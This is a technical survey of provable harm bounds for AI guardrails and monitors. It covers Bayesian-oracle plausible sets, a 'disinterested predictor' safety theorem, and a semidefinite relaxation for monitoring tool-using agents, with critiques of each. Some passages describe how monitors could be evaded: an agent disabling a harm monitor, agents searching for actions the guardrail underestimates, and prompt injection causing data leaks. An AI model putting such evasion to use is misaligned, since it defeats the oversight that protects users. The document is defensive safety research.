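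The theorem covers a family of distributions over starting states and scores, not a set of plausible networks. For the starting states, the family contains every mixture, in a fixed proportion, of a reference distribution and an arbitrary one. The credal set in the 20-outcome example has the same form. Dutta and colleagues assume that the true distribution of states and scores belongs to the family, and agreement among the three networks does nothing to establish this. They also assume that training minimizes the loss exactly, although in practice training uses 4,200 simulated runs.

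The proof shows that, at the minimum, the average overshoot above the upper limit is β/2. By Markov's inequality, the probability of overshooting by λβ or more is then at most (β/2)/(λβ) = 1/(2λ). The same holds below the lower limit, which gives 1/λ in total. This argument works for one distribution but has a gap for a family, because the loss depends on the largest average *squared* overshoot in the family, while the Markov bound depends on the largest average overshoot. The proof assumes that the same member has both, which may not be true.

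A small example shows that the guarantee can fail as a result. Take a single starting state, with β = 0.2 and λ = 20, and a family with two members:

- Under distribution A, the score is 100 with probability 0.001, −100 with probability 0.001, and otherwise 0.
- Under distribution B, the score is 4.01 with probability 0.1, and otherwise 0.

With both limits at 0, the average squared overshoot is 10 under A and about 1.6 under B, so A determines the loss. The average overshoot under A is 0.1, which equals β/2, and the loss is at its minimum. Widening the limits by λβ = 4 gives an interval from −4 to 4. By the theorem, this interval should contain the score with probability at least 0.95 under both distributions, but under B the probability is 0.90. The guarantee fails even though the loss is exactly minimized and the true distribution may be in the family.

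On ten simulated robots, with 4 to 47 numbers describing the starting state, at least 99.1% of 20,000 random starts scored above the computed lower limit, well over the theorem's 95% target. But those starts came from a uniform distribution, which is one member of the family. Another member could put its arbitrary part entirely on starting states that score below the limit. If such states exist and the arbitrary part exceeds 5%, the 95% guarantee fails for that member.

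Some of the good coverage also comes from the added margin. On the inverted pendulum task, the average interval was 0.042 wide when β was 0.001, and the margin accounts for 0.04 of this. Conformal prediction, a standard statistical method used for comparison, gave an interval 0.0012 wide.

Dutta and colleagues use a sound method for one step. The verification tool Sherlock finds the lowest prediction of the three networks over each explored region of starting states, instead of sampling states and keeping the lowest prediction. This removes the sampling error from that step, but doesn't show that the networks predict the simulator correctly.

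### Sound bounds over inputs and weights

Other methods compute bounds that hold for every member of a stated set. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds the probability of unsafe outputs when the input distributions and the dependence between them are only partly known. Its bounds hold for every input distribution that matches the stated information. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) also requires a property to hold for every input distribution in a set, and allows the network to be random, as in a Bayesian neural network. Neither method addresses which networks are plausible given the training data.

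*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) comes closer, because it uses intervals for the weights as well as the inputs. Suppose a tiny network computes s = w × ReLU(2v) and gives harm a probability of 1/(1 + e^(5 − s)). If v is between 0.8 and 1.2, the ReLU term is between 1.6 and 2.4. If w is between 0.5 and 1, s is at most 2.4, so the probability of harm is at most about 0.07. This bound holds for every network with weights in those intervals, while a sampled network with v = 1.1 and w = 0.8 would give 0.038. In larger networks, the same calculation usually gives a bound somewhat above the true maximum, as it did for inputs.

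The method uses such calculations to prove that whole boxes of weights are safe. The posterior probability of these boxes, counted without overlap, is a lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe. Subtracting it from one gives an outer bound on the probability that the network is unsafe. As in BEAVER, the method counts anything not yet proved safe as harmful.

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adds a lower bound on the probability that a network is unsafe. It uses an attack to search for an input on which a sampled network is unsafe, then uses interval propagation to check whether every network in the surrounding box is also unsafe on that input. The search may miss some unsafe boxes, but this only loosens the bound.

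Both limits concern a single posterior distribution. An analyst who wants the upper probability of harm over all networks that fit the data could instead take the largest harm probability that interval propagation allows in any box. To show that this is an outer bound, the analyst would have to prove that the boxes contain every such network. Boxes around five trained networks cover those with similar weights, but networks with very different weights may fit the data just as well.

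## Harm bounds taken over plausible theories of the world

A set of models is useful for a safety limit only if there is reason to think it contains the right one, and there is no such reason for a handful of trained networks. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which is about the verifier in a guaranteed safe AI system, Bengio and colleagues construct a set of theories and prove that, under some strong assumptions, it contains the true one with a probability the analyst can choose. Their guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes, blocks the action if any theory in the set gives it too high a probability of harm.

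The theories are like a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the members vote, the majority may approve an action that the correct member considers dangerous. If the committee instead adopts the highest harm probability that any member gives, that number cannot be lower than the correct member's.

### The plausible set

A theory here is a probability distribution over everything the system might observe, together with a probability of harm for each action. Each theory has a posterior weight that measures how credible it is given the data. This is its prior weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to the data, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. Suppose four theories remain when an agent proposes an action.

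| Theory | Posterior weight | Running total | Harm if the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

To form the plausible set, the analyst chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and lists the theories from most to least probable. A theory is in the set if its weight is at least α times the running total of weights, including its own. With α = 0.05, theory D is excluded because its weight is below 0.05, and the largest harm probability in the set is 0.02. With α = 0.01, theory D is included and the largest is 0.60. If the limit on harm probability is 0.05, the guardrail allows the action when α = 0.05 and blocks it when α = 0.01. The posterior average harm probability is about 0.025, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action.

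Further down the list, the weights never rise and the running total never falls, so once one theory fails the test, all later ones fail too. The set is finite even if the list is infinite, because each new member multiplies the running total by at least 1/(1 − α) and the total cannot exceed one. With α = 0.001 and a top theory of weight 0.1, the set has at most 2,302 members.

### Why the true theory stays in the set

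Proposition 4.5 in the paper gives the guarantee. It assumes that the analyst has a finite or countable list of theories, that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight p above zero, and that the posterior weights are exact. The analyst chooses an acceptable failure probability δ and sets α below δp. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max P(harm | theory), taken over the plausible set,

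for every action and at every time. The observations need not be independent of one another, which matters for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight. This inverse does not rise on average when the true theory generates the data. For example, suppose a coin is fair, a rival theory says it lands heads 90% of the time, and both theories start with weight 0.5. The inverse weight of the true theory starts at 2. Heads raises it to 2.8 and tails lowers it to 1.2, and since the two are equally likely, the average is still 2.

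By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that does not rise on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Suppose the true theory's starting weight p is 0.02 and δ is 0.05. The inverse of the weight starts at 50, so it ever reaches 1,000 with probability at most 0.05. The true theory's weight therefore stays above 0.001 forever with probability at least 0.95. Every theory with a weight of at least α is in the plausible set, because the running total is at most one. Setting α just below 0.001 therefore keeps the true theory in the set with probability at least 0.95.

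The proof establishes that the true theory is in the set, but not which member it is. Even the least probable member could be the true theory, so the maximum has to cover the whole set. If a program skips the true theory, the value it reports may still be high enough, since another theory may give a higher probability of harm, but the proposition no longer guarantees this.

The true theory's prior weight, p, is unknown and may be tiny. A common kind of prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. If the true theory takes 100 bits, p is about 8 × 10^−31, and for δ = 0.05 the analyst needs α below 4 × 10^−32. With α that small, the set will contain almost any alarming theory that the data have not firmly ruled out. A better proof would not help much, because Bengio and colleagues give an example in which one misleading observation, with probability δ, permanently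 cuts the true theory's weight to about δ times its prior weight.

They also prove two simpler bounds. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the theories are all different, the true theory eventually has the highest weight. From then on, the analyst can pick the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability and use its harm probability as the limit. The true theory has at least as much weight as the chosen one, and its product is no larger, so its harm probability cannot be higher. In the table, the analyst would choose D, with a product of 0.012. But the theorem does not include a figure for how much data is enough, so a user cannot tell whether the limit is valid yet.

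The other bound does not require independence. It is the largest product divided by δp, which here is 0.012/0.001 = 12. This bound is sound but useless, because a probability can't exceed 1.

Taking the maximum over theories can also help when more data would not distinguish between them. Suppose that under one theory harm counts whenever it happens, and under another it counts only when a monitoring system records it. As long as the monitor works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative weights never change. If α is small enough, both are very likely to stay in the plausible set. The guardrail can then block an action that would disable the monitor, provided tampering is harmful under the first theory. It has to block the first attempt, because data from a disabled monitor would favor the second theory.

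### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has, but a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all theories start with equal weight.

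The agent tends to choose arms with high expected rewards, but the machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. An explosion ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 25 pulls. The experiment compared four kinds of guardrail, each of which blocks an arm if the arm's estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit C.

| Guardrail | Harm probability it uses |
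|---|---|
| Plausible set | The highest that any theory in the set gives |
| Largest product | That of the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability |
| Posterior average | The average over all theories, weighted by the posterior |
| Cheating | That of the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know |

Each setting ran for 10,000 episodes. The cheating guardrail almost eliminated deaths when C was small, but not when C was 0.1. This is because C limits the risk of each pull, and 25 pulls with a risk of 0.1 each would cause an explosion about 93% of the time. The posterior average also prevented deaths when C was small. At larger values of C, it allowed many deaths and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

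The results for the plausible set depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, the set contained few theories and the guardrail rarely blocked anything. The agent died frequently but often earned more. The exception was C = 0.1, where early explosions began to reduce its reward. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, so both deaths and rewards were low. Intermediate values gave results similar to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The largest-product guardrail was about as cautious as the plausible set with a low α, even though the bandit violates that guardrail's assumptions.

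A small α makes the guardrail very restrictive. Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the proposition applies only if α is below δ/1,024. Before the first pull, all the weights are equal, so the plausible set contains all 1,024 theories, including the one in which every feature yields a reward. Under that theory, an arm with five features has an average reward of 5. The explosion threshold is the expected value of the best arm's average reward, about 4.1, and the arm's harm probability is about 0.82, compared with a posterior average harm probability of about 0.15. With C = 0.1, the guardrail would at first allow only arms with at most two features. About 57% of episodes have no such arm and end before the first pull, because an episode stops when the guardrail blocks every arm.

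In a separate run without guardrails or explosions, Bengio and colleagues measured how often the highest harm probability in the plausible set exceeded the true one. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theory guarantees. However, this high overall frequency came from less dangerous actions. Among actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually produced an underestimate.

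*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* presents its experiments as toy settings that allow exact Bayesian calculations, and a computer can easily go through 1,024 theories. The underestimates at large α therefore come from sets of theories that were too small. The experiment does not test what happens when a program searches only part of a set.

### Theories that a sample misses

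A theory of the real world would be enormous, and no program could list all the candidates. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. They suggest training a neural network to sample cautious theories. The network could run at a low "temperature", which concentrates the samples on the theories that best meet its objective.

A perfect sampler draws theories independently, each with probability equal to its posterior weight. The probability that n draws all miss a theory with weight 0.001 is 0.999^n. If that theory is true and every drawn theory gives a lower probability of harm, the reported limit is too low.

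This can happen even if the true theory stays in the plausible set, so its probability must be added to δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δp. In that case, n draws miss it with probability at most (1 − δp)^n. For any one decision, the probability that the reported limit is too low is therefore at most

δ + (1 − δp)^n.

With δ = 0.05 and p = 0.02, as before, δp is 0.001.

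| Posterior draws | Probability of missing a theory of weight 0.001 | Upper limit on total failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.955 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.418 |
| 3,000 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 4,603 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.05005 |

Quoting a 5% failure probability after 1,000 draws leaves out most of the risk. This is easy to fix here, since 4,603 draws reduce the total to 6%. The proposition covers all decisions at once, but the sampling term applies to each decision separately, so keeping the total at 6% over 100 decisions takes 9,206 new draws for each decision. If the true theory instead needs 100 bits, a single decision takes about 10^32 draws.

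Sampling cautious theories more often can greatly reduce the number of draws needed to find one. Suppose the theory with weight 0.001 gives harm a probability of 0.8, and the others give 0.01 on average. A sampler that draws theories in proportion to weight times harm probability would pick this one about 7.4% of the time. It would need 60 draws to reduce the probability of missing the theory to 0.01, while sampling from the posterior would take 4,603.

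All these figures assume that the sampler draws each theory with the intended probability. A trained network only approximates these probabilities, and it may almost never generate some kinds of theory. The true theory may then be missing from even a very large sample, like the warehouse model that came up once in a million draws. Without a known limit on the sampler's error, we don't know how much to add to δ, so we can't state a failure probability for the method. Methods that move step by step from one theory to the next have a related problem, because their draws are not independent and they can stay among similar theories for a long time.

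*Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, a talk announcement from GS AI seminars, raises the more worrying possibility that training the estimator could create loopholes with an optimistic bias about harm. The sample would then tend to miss the theories that matter most.

An analyst could restore the guarantee by proving that the sampler draws every plausible theory at least half as often as its weight requires, and then taking about twice as many draws. The paper does not provide such a proof for a neural network.

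Listing theories avoids sampling error and allows an early stop. Suppose a program lists theories in any order and tracks the remaining posterior weight. Once that weight is below δp, no unlisted theory can have a weight of δp or more, so the true theory is on the list with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest harm probability on the list is then a valid limit. In the four-theory example, a program that has listed A, B and C has 0.02 of the weight left, which is above 0.001, so it must continue and will find D. For general credal sets, the remaining weight gives no information about the maximum, but it is informative here because the true theory has a minimum weight. Proving how much weight remains is difficult because it requires a limit on how well the unlisted theories fit the data.

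### Problems that remain open

One of Bengio's colleagues, announcing the paper online, agreed that obtaining a Bayesian oracle is the hard part and described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. The paper lists six open problems, including the search for cautious theories.

Excessive caution is another problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful, as the bandit results suggest. Bengio and colleagues propose that a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior might help. Computing the posterior is also a problem, and they point to recent progress in training networks to approximate posteriors. They would also like bounds that work with partial theories, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, since a full theory of the evidence is probably too large to handle. Someone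 also has to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability.

Partial theories might also relax the assumption that the true theory is on the list. That assumption is hard to defend for the real world, and the bound can fail when it is false. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories give heads a probability of 0.4 or 0.6. The posterior then swings between the two theories forever, and each is nearly certain at times. If heads means harm, the reported bound is 0.4 whenever the 0.6 theory drops out of the plausible set, which is below the true value of 0.5.

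The last item on their list is approximation error, which can affect the guarantee even when the search is complete. Suppose the true theory's weight is 0.001 but a network estimates it as 0.0001. If α is 0.0009, the program will probably exclude the theory. If the analyst knew that the estimates were never more than ten times too low, a smaller α would correct for the error but would also make the bound more cautious. The harm probabilities can have similar errors. Bengio and colleagues ask how to correct for these errors conservatively, and how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions has not learned to exploit them.

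### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The worry about optimistic bias is central to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with a different kind of bound. It describes a network trained to estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Training must never reward the network for the effects of its answers on the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that such a predictor can forecast harm without acquiring goals that would lead it to hide harm.

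The predictor also serves as a guardrail. It estimates the log-odds of harm both for releasing an answer and for withholding it, where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) and p is the probability of harm. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by more than a set amount. For example, an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the log-odds by about 0.69.

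This guardrail uses one posterior probability, an average over theories, rather than the maximum over a plausible set. An average is much less sensitive to an incomplete search. Missing a theory of weight 0.001 can lower the average by at most 0.001, but it could lower a maximum from 0.8 to 0.01. However, the average does not bound the harm probability under the true theory. In the four-theory example, the average is 0.025 even if D is true and the harm probability is therefore 0.60.

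The predictor can answer directly or average over a small sample of possible explanations. With ideal training, the two answers would agree. *Latent Coherence* (2026) aims to test this kind of agreement in current language models, and notes that earlier work found them violating simpler rules of probability. Agreement would be reassuring but would not prove the answer right, because both methods could miss the same hazard.

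The safety theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm, compared with never answering, by more than a chosen threshold. The theorem groups predictors into bands with similar training loss and states that, at every step of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. After training, the dangerous fraction in every band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and the same limit holds for all bands combined. If R_shell were one in a billion and training could raise the fraction a thousandfold, the limit would be one in a million.

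The two numbers are hard to know. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Their example is a chatbot that harms 100 users through 100 wrongly approved replies each. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this figure only gives a sense of scale and that the theorem does not assume independence. If a single flaw caused all the errors, the fraction would instead be 1%.

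R_shell is a maximum over bands, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a search for dangerous predictors can show only that R_shell is large. If 1,000 random predictors from one band included no dangerous ones, the analyst could conclude with 95% confidence only that the dangerous fraction in that band is below 0.3%, a much weaker bound than one in a billion. Random networks also almost never have low loss, so ordinary sampling would rarely reach the bands that matter most after training.

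The paper proposes a safety margin to allow for estimation error. Suppose the predictor's estimate is within 0.01 of the posterior probability, except on a small share of queries. A system that must keep the posterior probability of harm below 0.05 could then accept only estimates below 0.04. The paper assumes that the error shrinks as training continues, but leaves the problem of calculating it for a particular network to future work.

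The share of queries with larger errors also matters if an agent chooses what to ask. If one query in 1,000 has an error above the margin, an agent that tries 1,000 unrelated actions has about a 63% chance of finding at least one such query. An agent that searches for actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates could find one much faster. Bengio and colleagues analyze neither adversarial queries nor harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. Missing a hazard because the predictor's search was too short would often be a mistake of the latter kind.

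The theorem also measures danger under the posterior, not in the true world. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the posterior may give it a very low probability, and a predictor that matches the posterior exactly will do the same. In the paper's simpler fallback result, the system becomes safe in this sense as the predictor approaches the posterior. This result assumes, without proof, that a guardrail based on the exact posterior is safe over a whole deployment.

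Limits on single answers do not ensure this, because small increases can add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the increases add, the total is 5, which raises a probability of 0.001 to about 0.13. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among a limited number of answers. This would work only if we first knew how the separate increases combine.

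## Risk limits for AI agents that call tools

If we know roughly how likely each of several failures is, but not how they depend on each other, we can still put an upper limit on the risk that they lead to harm. The credal set contains every form of dependence that fits the known error rates, and the upper probability is the risk under the worst of them. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, reading files and sending messages.

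An agent that emails contracts for a company might send confidential data to an outsider, either by mistake or because it followed instructions hidden in a document. Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose a monitor that checks each action before it happens. It computes an upper bound on the probability that the action leaks sensitive data, and blocks the action if this bound exceeds a threshold.

Earlier monitors of this kind worked only with facts that are true or false, so they had to convert each probability to yes or no. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.45 that one message mentions a secret client and 0.25 that another does. With a cut-off of 0.5, such a monitor treats both messages as harmless, although the probability that at least one mentions the client could be as high as 0.70.

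### The redaction example

An employee asks an agent to redact a.txt, combine the result with b.txt, copy the combined file and send the copy to a vendor. A classifier estimates that a.txt is sensitive with probability 0.9 and b.txt with probability 0.2. The redaction tool has failed in 10% of past uses. The agent leaks sensitive data if b.txt is sensitive, or if a.txt is sensitive and the redaction fails.

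Most programs for this kind of calculation assume that the three facts are independent. The redacted file is then still sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability of a leak is

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

Nothing in the evidence supports independence. In the worst case, the redaction fails only when a.txt is sensitive and b.txt is not, and the probability of a leak is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.300. This is the maximum under any form of dependence, because every leak requires either a failed redaction or a sensitive b.txt. If the company blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more, a monitor that assumes independence allows the file to be sent, while one that uses the upper probability blocks it.

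The difference can be much larger. Suppose the agent runs the redaction tool twice on the same file. If the failures were independent, both runs would fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But a tool that overlooks a name once will probably overlook it again, so the true probability may be close to 0.1.

### The exact program and its relaxation

Solko-Breslin and colleagues write the security policy in Datalog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. Each command the agent runs adds rules, such as the rule that a copy is sensitive if the original is. The redaction example has six facts: whether each of the five files is sensitive, and whether the redaction fails. A state makes each fact true or false, so there are 2^6 = 64 states.

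A linear program then finds the upper probability exactly. It assigns a probability to every state and maximizes the total for the states in which the outgoing file is sensitive. The probabilities must sum to one, agree with the known range for each original fact, and be zero for the 56 states that break a rule. The number of states doubles with every added fact, so 40 facts give more than a trillion states, far too many for a monitor that has to return a result within seconds.

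The relaxation keeps only the probability of each fact and the joint probability of each pair, arranged in a symmetric matrix M. This matrix has 28 distinct entries for six facts and 861 for 40. These probabilities are enough to express the rules on average. The probability of "u and w" is an entry of M, and the probability of "u or w" is the sum of their probabilities minus that entry. A rule with more than two inputs can be split into two-input steps.

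Some matrices of this form do not come from any probability distribution. Ruling them all out would be too slow, so the relaxation only requires M to be positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the facts may have a negative average square. For example, this condition rules out three mutually exclusive events with probability 0.5 each, because the number of events that occur would have a variance of 1.5 − 1.5² = −0.75. Maximizing a linear quantity over such matrices is semidefinite programming, which takes polynomial time.

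The relaxation never underestimates the risk. For any distribution that the exact program allows, the matrix M of its actual probabilities and joint probabilities satisfies every constraint of the relaxation and gives the same probability of a leak. The relaxation therefore includes every case that the exact program considers, so its maximum is an outer bound.

An engineer who knows that two facts are positively correlated, negatively correlated or independent can add this as a constraint. The constraint contains the product of two unknown probabilities. The relaxation replaces this product with a new variable, restricted by linear inequalities that the true product always satisfies. The bound is then guaranteed only for distributions with the stated correlations, so it may be too low if the engineer is wrong about them.

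### How loose the bound can be

The relaxation as printed bounds the probability of a leak in the redaction example at about 0.498 instead of 0.300. Its constraints allow the joint probability of a sensitive a.txt and a failed redaction to be as high as 0.18, even though the redaction fails with probability only 0.1. They also allow a joint probability of −0.118 for the two files that the agent combines. The probability of a leak can then reach 0.18 + 0.2 + 0.118 = 0.498. This is still a valid upper bound, but it is about 0.198 too high.

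Adding the Fréchet limits fixes this. Under these limits, the joint probability of two events is at most the smaller of their probabilities and at least the larger of zero and their sum minus one. Every probability distribution satisfies these limits, so the proof still holds, and the bound for the example drops to exactly 0.300. The relaxation rarely blocked safe actions in the tests, which suggests that the program used these limits or something similar.

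The bound is still somewhat loose with the Fréchet limits, because the relaxation enforces each rule only on average. Suppose an agent copies b.txt and then combines the copy with the original. The result is sensitive with probability 0.2. The relaxation requires the copy and the original to have the same probability of being sensitive, but it allows them to be sensitive in different cases, which gives 0.4. Adding an equation that sets the probability that both are sensitive equal to that of b.txt would remove this error.

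### Tests on recorded agent runs

The main tests started from 197 command sequences in Intercode-NL2Bash, a collection of tasks for the Linux command line, and 377 recorded agent runs from ATBench, a safety benchmark. The Intercode sequences did not send data anywhere, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues added a final step that did. They randomly generated the classifiers' error ranges and the redaction tools' failure rates. They solved the exact linear program to get correct answers for comparison, so they had to exclude every run with more than 12 original facts and rules in total. They do not say how many runs were left.

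In these tests, a method should block an action if the action's exact upper probability of a leak is above the threshold. The table gives the percentage of these actions that each method blocked. The results therefore measure how well each method computes the upper probability, not how many real leaks it would prevent.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Yes/no monitor | Monte Carlo | Praline | Relaxation |
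|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercode | 0.2 | 71.6 | 60.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Intercode | 0.5 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Intercode | 0.8 | 93.9 | 63.6 | 100 | 100 |
| ATBench | 0.2 | 83.5 | 88.4 | 100 | 100 |
| ATBench | 0.5 | 95.0 | 91.9 | 100 | 100 |
| ATBench | 0.8 | 96.5 | 78.7 | 100 | 100 |

Praline, an earlier program from *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025), also computes outer bounds. The Monte Carlo baseline ran 10,000 simulations of each agent run. In each simulation, it drew a probability for each original fact uniformly from the fact's range, decided at random whether the fact was true, and applied the rules. It reported the share of simulations that ended in a leak.

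A monitor could block every risky action by blocking everything, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues also measured the share of blocks that were justified. For the relaxation, that share was 100% in every row except ATBench at 0.8, where it was 98.3%.

### Two faults in the Monte Carlo baseline

Solko-Breslin and colleagues attribute the baseline's missed actions to its independence assumption. But the baseline also averages over each range, although the worst case is usually at the upper end. Suppose the agent combines two files, each with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 of being sensitive. The baseline in effect uses 0.2 for both and gives about 0.36 as the probability that at least one is sensitive. Using 0.3 for both, while still assuming independence, would give 0.51, and the upper probability is 0.60. In this example, averaging accounts for 0.15 of the shortfall and independence for 0.09.

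A second experiment on Intercode separates the two faults. It changed the baseline to use the upper end of every range but kept the assumption of independence. The upper end is the right choice here because making a file more likely to be sensitive can never make a leak less likely.

| Threshold | Blocked when averaging over ranges | Blocked when using upper ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 95.8% |
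| 0.5 | 70.2% | 83.0% |
| 0.8 | 63.6% | 93.9% |

The rounded percentages are consistent with 95, 47 and 33 actions at the three thresholds in both experiments. If those counts are right, the baseline missed 38 of the 95 actions at the lowest threshold when it averaged and 4 when it used the upper ends. Over all three thresholds, the misses fell from 64 to 14. Most of the first experiment's misses therefore came from averaging, and using the upper ends, a much simpler change than semidefinite programming, would have removed them. The remaining misses came mainly from assuming independence, which had the largest effect at a threshold of 0.5.

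The changed baseline also blocked a few actions that it should have allowed. At a threshold of 0.2, only 96.8% of its blocks were justified. Assuming independence can't explain this, because when the dependence is unknown, the credal set includes the case where all facts are independent, so the exact probability for that case never exceeds the upper probability. The likely cause is simulation noise, which is about 0.004 for a probability of 0.2 and 10,000 simulations.

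### Files with known correlations

In some runs of the second experiment, the monitor had some information about the dependence. In the most correlated version, all the original files were positively correlated and all the redaction failures were independent. Monte Carlo now blocked every action it should have, but at a threshold of 0.2 only 60.6% of its blocks were justified, compared with 98.2% for the relaxation. Solko-Breslin and colleagues conclude that assuming independence can overestimate the risk when files are positively correlated.

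This conclusion does not follow from the printed constraint, which requires the covariance of two positively correlated facts to be at least zero. Independent facts have zero covariance, so the independent case is still in the credal set, and its risk cannot exceed the upper probability. A sound monitor for this set must therefore block everything that Monte Carlo blocks, apart from errors due to noise, but the relaxation blocked much less.

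The description of the experiment calls the files "strictly positively correlated", but requiring the covariance to be above zero would not change the supremum, because the covariance could still be arbitrarily close to zero. For example, in Praline, Wang and colleagues define positive correlation strictly, and their upper limit for "u or w" in that case is the value under independence.

The experiment must therefore have used a stronger constraint, perhaps that the cases in which each file is sensitive overlap as much as their probabilities allow. If the agent combines two files that are each sensitive with probability 0.2, this constraint would mean that either both are sensitive or neither is.

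| What the monitor knows about the two files | Upper probability that the result is sensitive |
|---|---|
| Nothing about their dependence | 0.40 |
| Covariance at least zero | 0.36 |
| Sensitive in exactly the same cases | 0.20 |

Monte Carlo would give about 0.36, which is correct for the constraint in the second row but far too high for the one in the third. An engineer may know that files from the same folder tend to be sensitive together without knowing how strongly. Using the third row in that situation could give an unsafe limit of 0.20 when the true risk is close to 0.36.

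### What the solver proves

The soundness theorem applies to the exact maximum of the relaxation, which the solver only approximates. Solko-Breslin and colleagues used the Splitting Conic Solver (SCS), which improves a trial solution until its errors fall below a tolerance. CRAN's *Package 'scs'* lists default tolerances of 0.0001. A trial solution may slightly violate the constraints, so its value can be above or below the true maximum. In the redaction example, the solver might return 0.29995, and a company that blocks at 0.30 would send the file.

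Solko-Breslin and colleagues report no correction for this. *Globally Solving Concave Quadratic Programs via Doubly Nonnegative Relaxation* (2023) notes the same problem in a related method and warns that neither of the two values an approximate solver produces is guaranteed to be at or above the true maximum. The relaxation missed no risky action in the tests, which suggests any errors were small, but the tests would reveal a small error only if an upper probability lay just above a threshold.

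Solver errors can be serious. *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations* (Roux, 2022) gives an example in which a solver was used to find a polynomial that stays nonnegative while a small program runs. The solver returned a polynomial without any warning, but its value falls to about −2.4 after three rounds if both variables start at 1.06, which the program's specification allows.

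We can get a sound limit from an approximate solution by using the dual problem. The dual assigns a multiplier to each constraint, and by weak duality any valid set of multipliers gives an outer bound. The multipliers are valid if a matrix S calculated from them is positive semidefinite, which means that its smallest eigenvalue is not negative. A solver's multipliers often narrowly fail this test. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of S is −d. For every M that the relaxation allows, this failure can change the bound by at most d times the sum of M's diagonal entries. Those entries are 1 and the probabilities of the n facts, so they sum to at most n + 1. It follows that

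upper probability ≤ dual value + d × (n + 1).

In the redaction example n is 6. If the dual value is 0.29995 and d is 0.00002, the corrected limit is 0.29995 + 0.00014 = 0.30009, and the monitor blocks the file. (Before calculating S, the program must set to zero any multiplier with the wrong sign. If there are correlation constraints, it must also allow for errors in the variables that replace the products, which is possible because they have known limits.)

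Jansson, Chaykin and Keil proved a general theorem of this kind in *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*. They show that the correction takes very little computation compared with solving the problem, provided the size of M has a known limit, as it does here. They also cite a study in which 32 of 85 standard test problems were ill-posed, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the data could leave the problem or its dual without a valid solution. The monitor's relaxation becomes ill-posed whenever a fact is certain, for example when a command always creates a sensitive file. Replacing such facts with constants before calling the solver avoids this.

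The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the smallest eigenvalue. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of correction to verify neural networks. While improving the multipliers, they estimated the eigenvalue with Lanczos, a fast iterative method. Lanczos approaches the smallest eigenvalue from above, so stopping early makes the correction too small. They therefore computed all the eigenvalues directly for the final bound, which took five minutes on a large network instead of 0.2 seconds. The monitor's matrices are much smaller, so the direct calculation would be fast.

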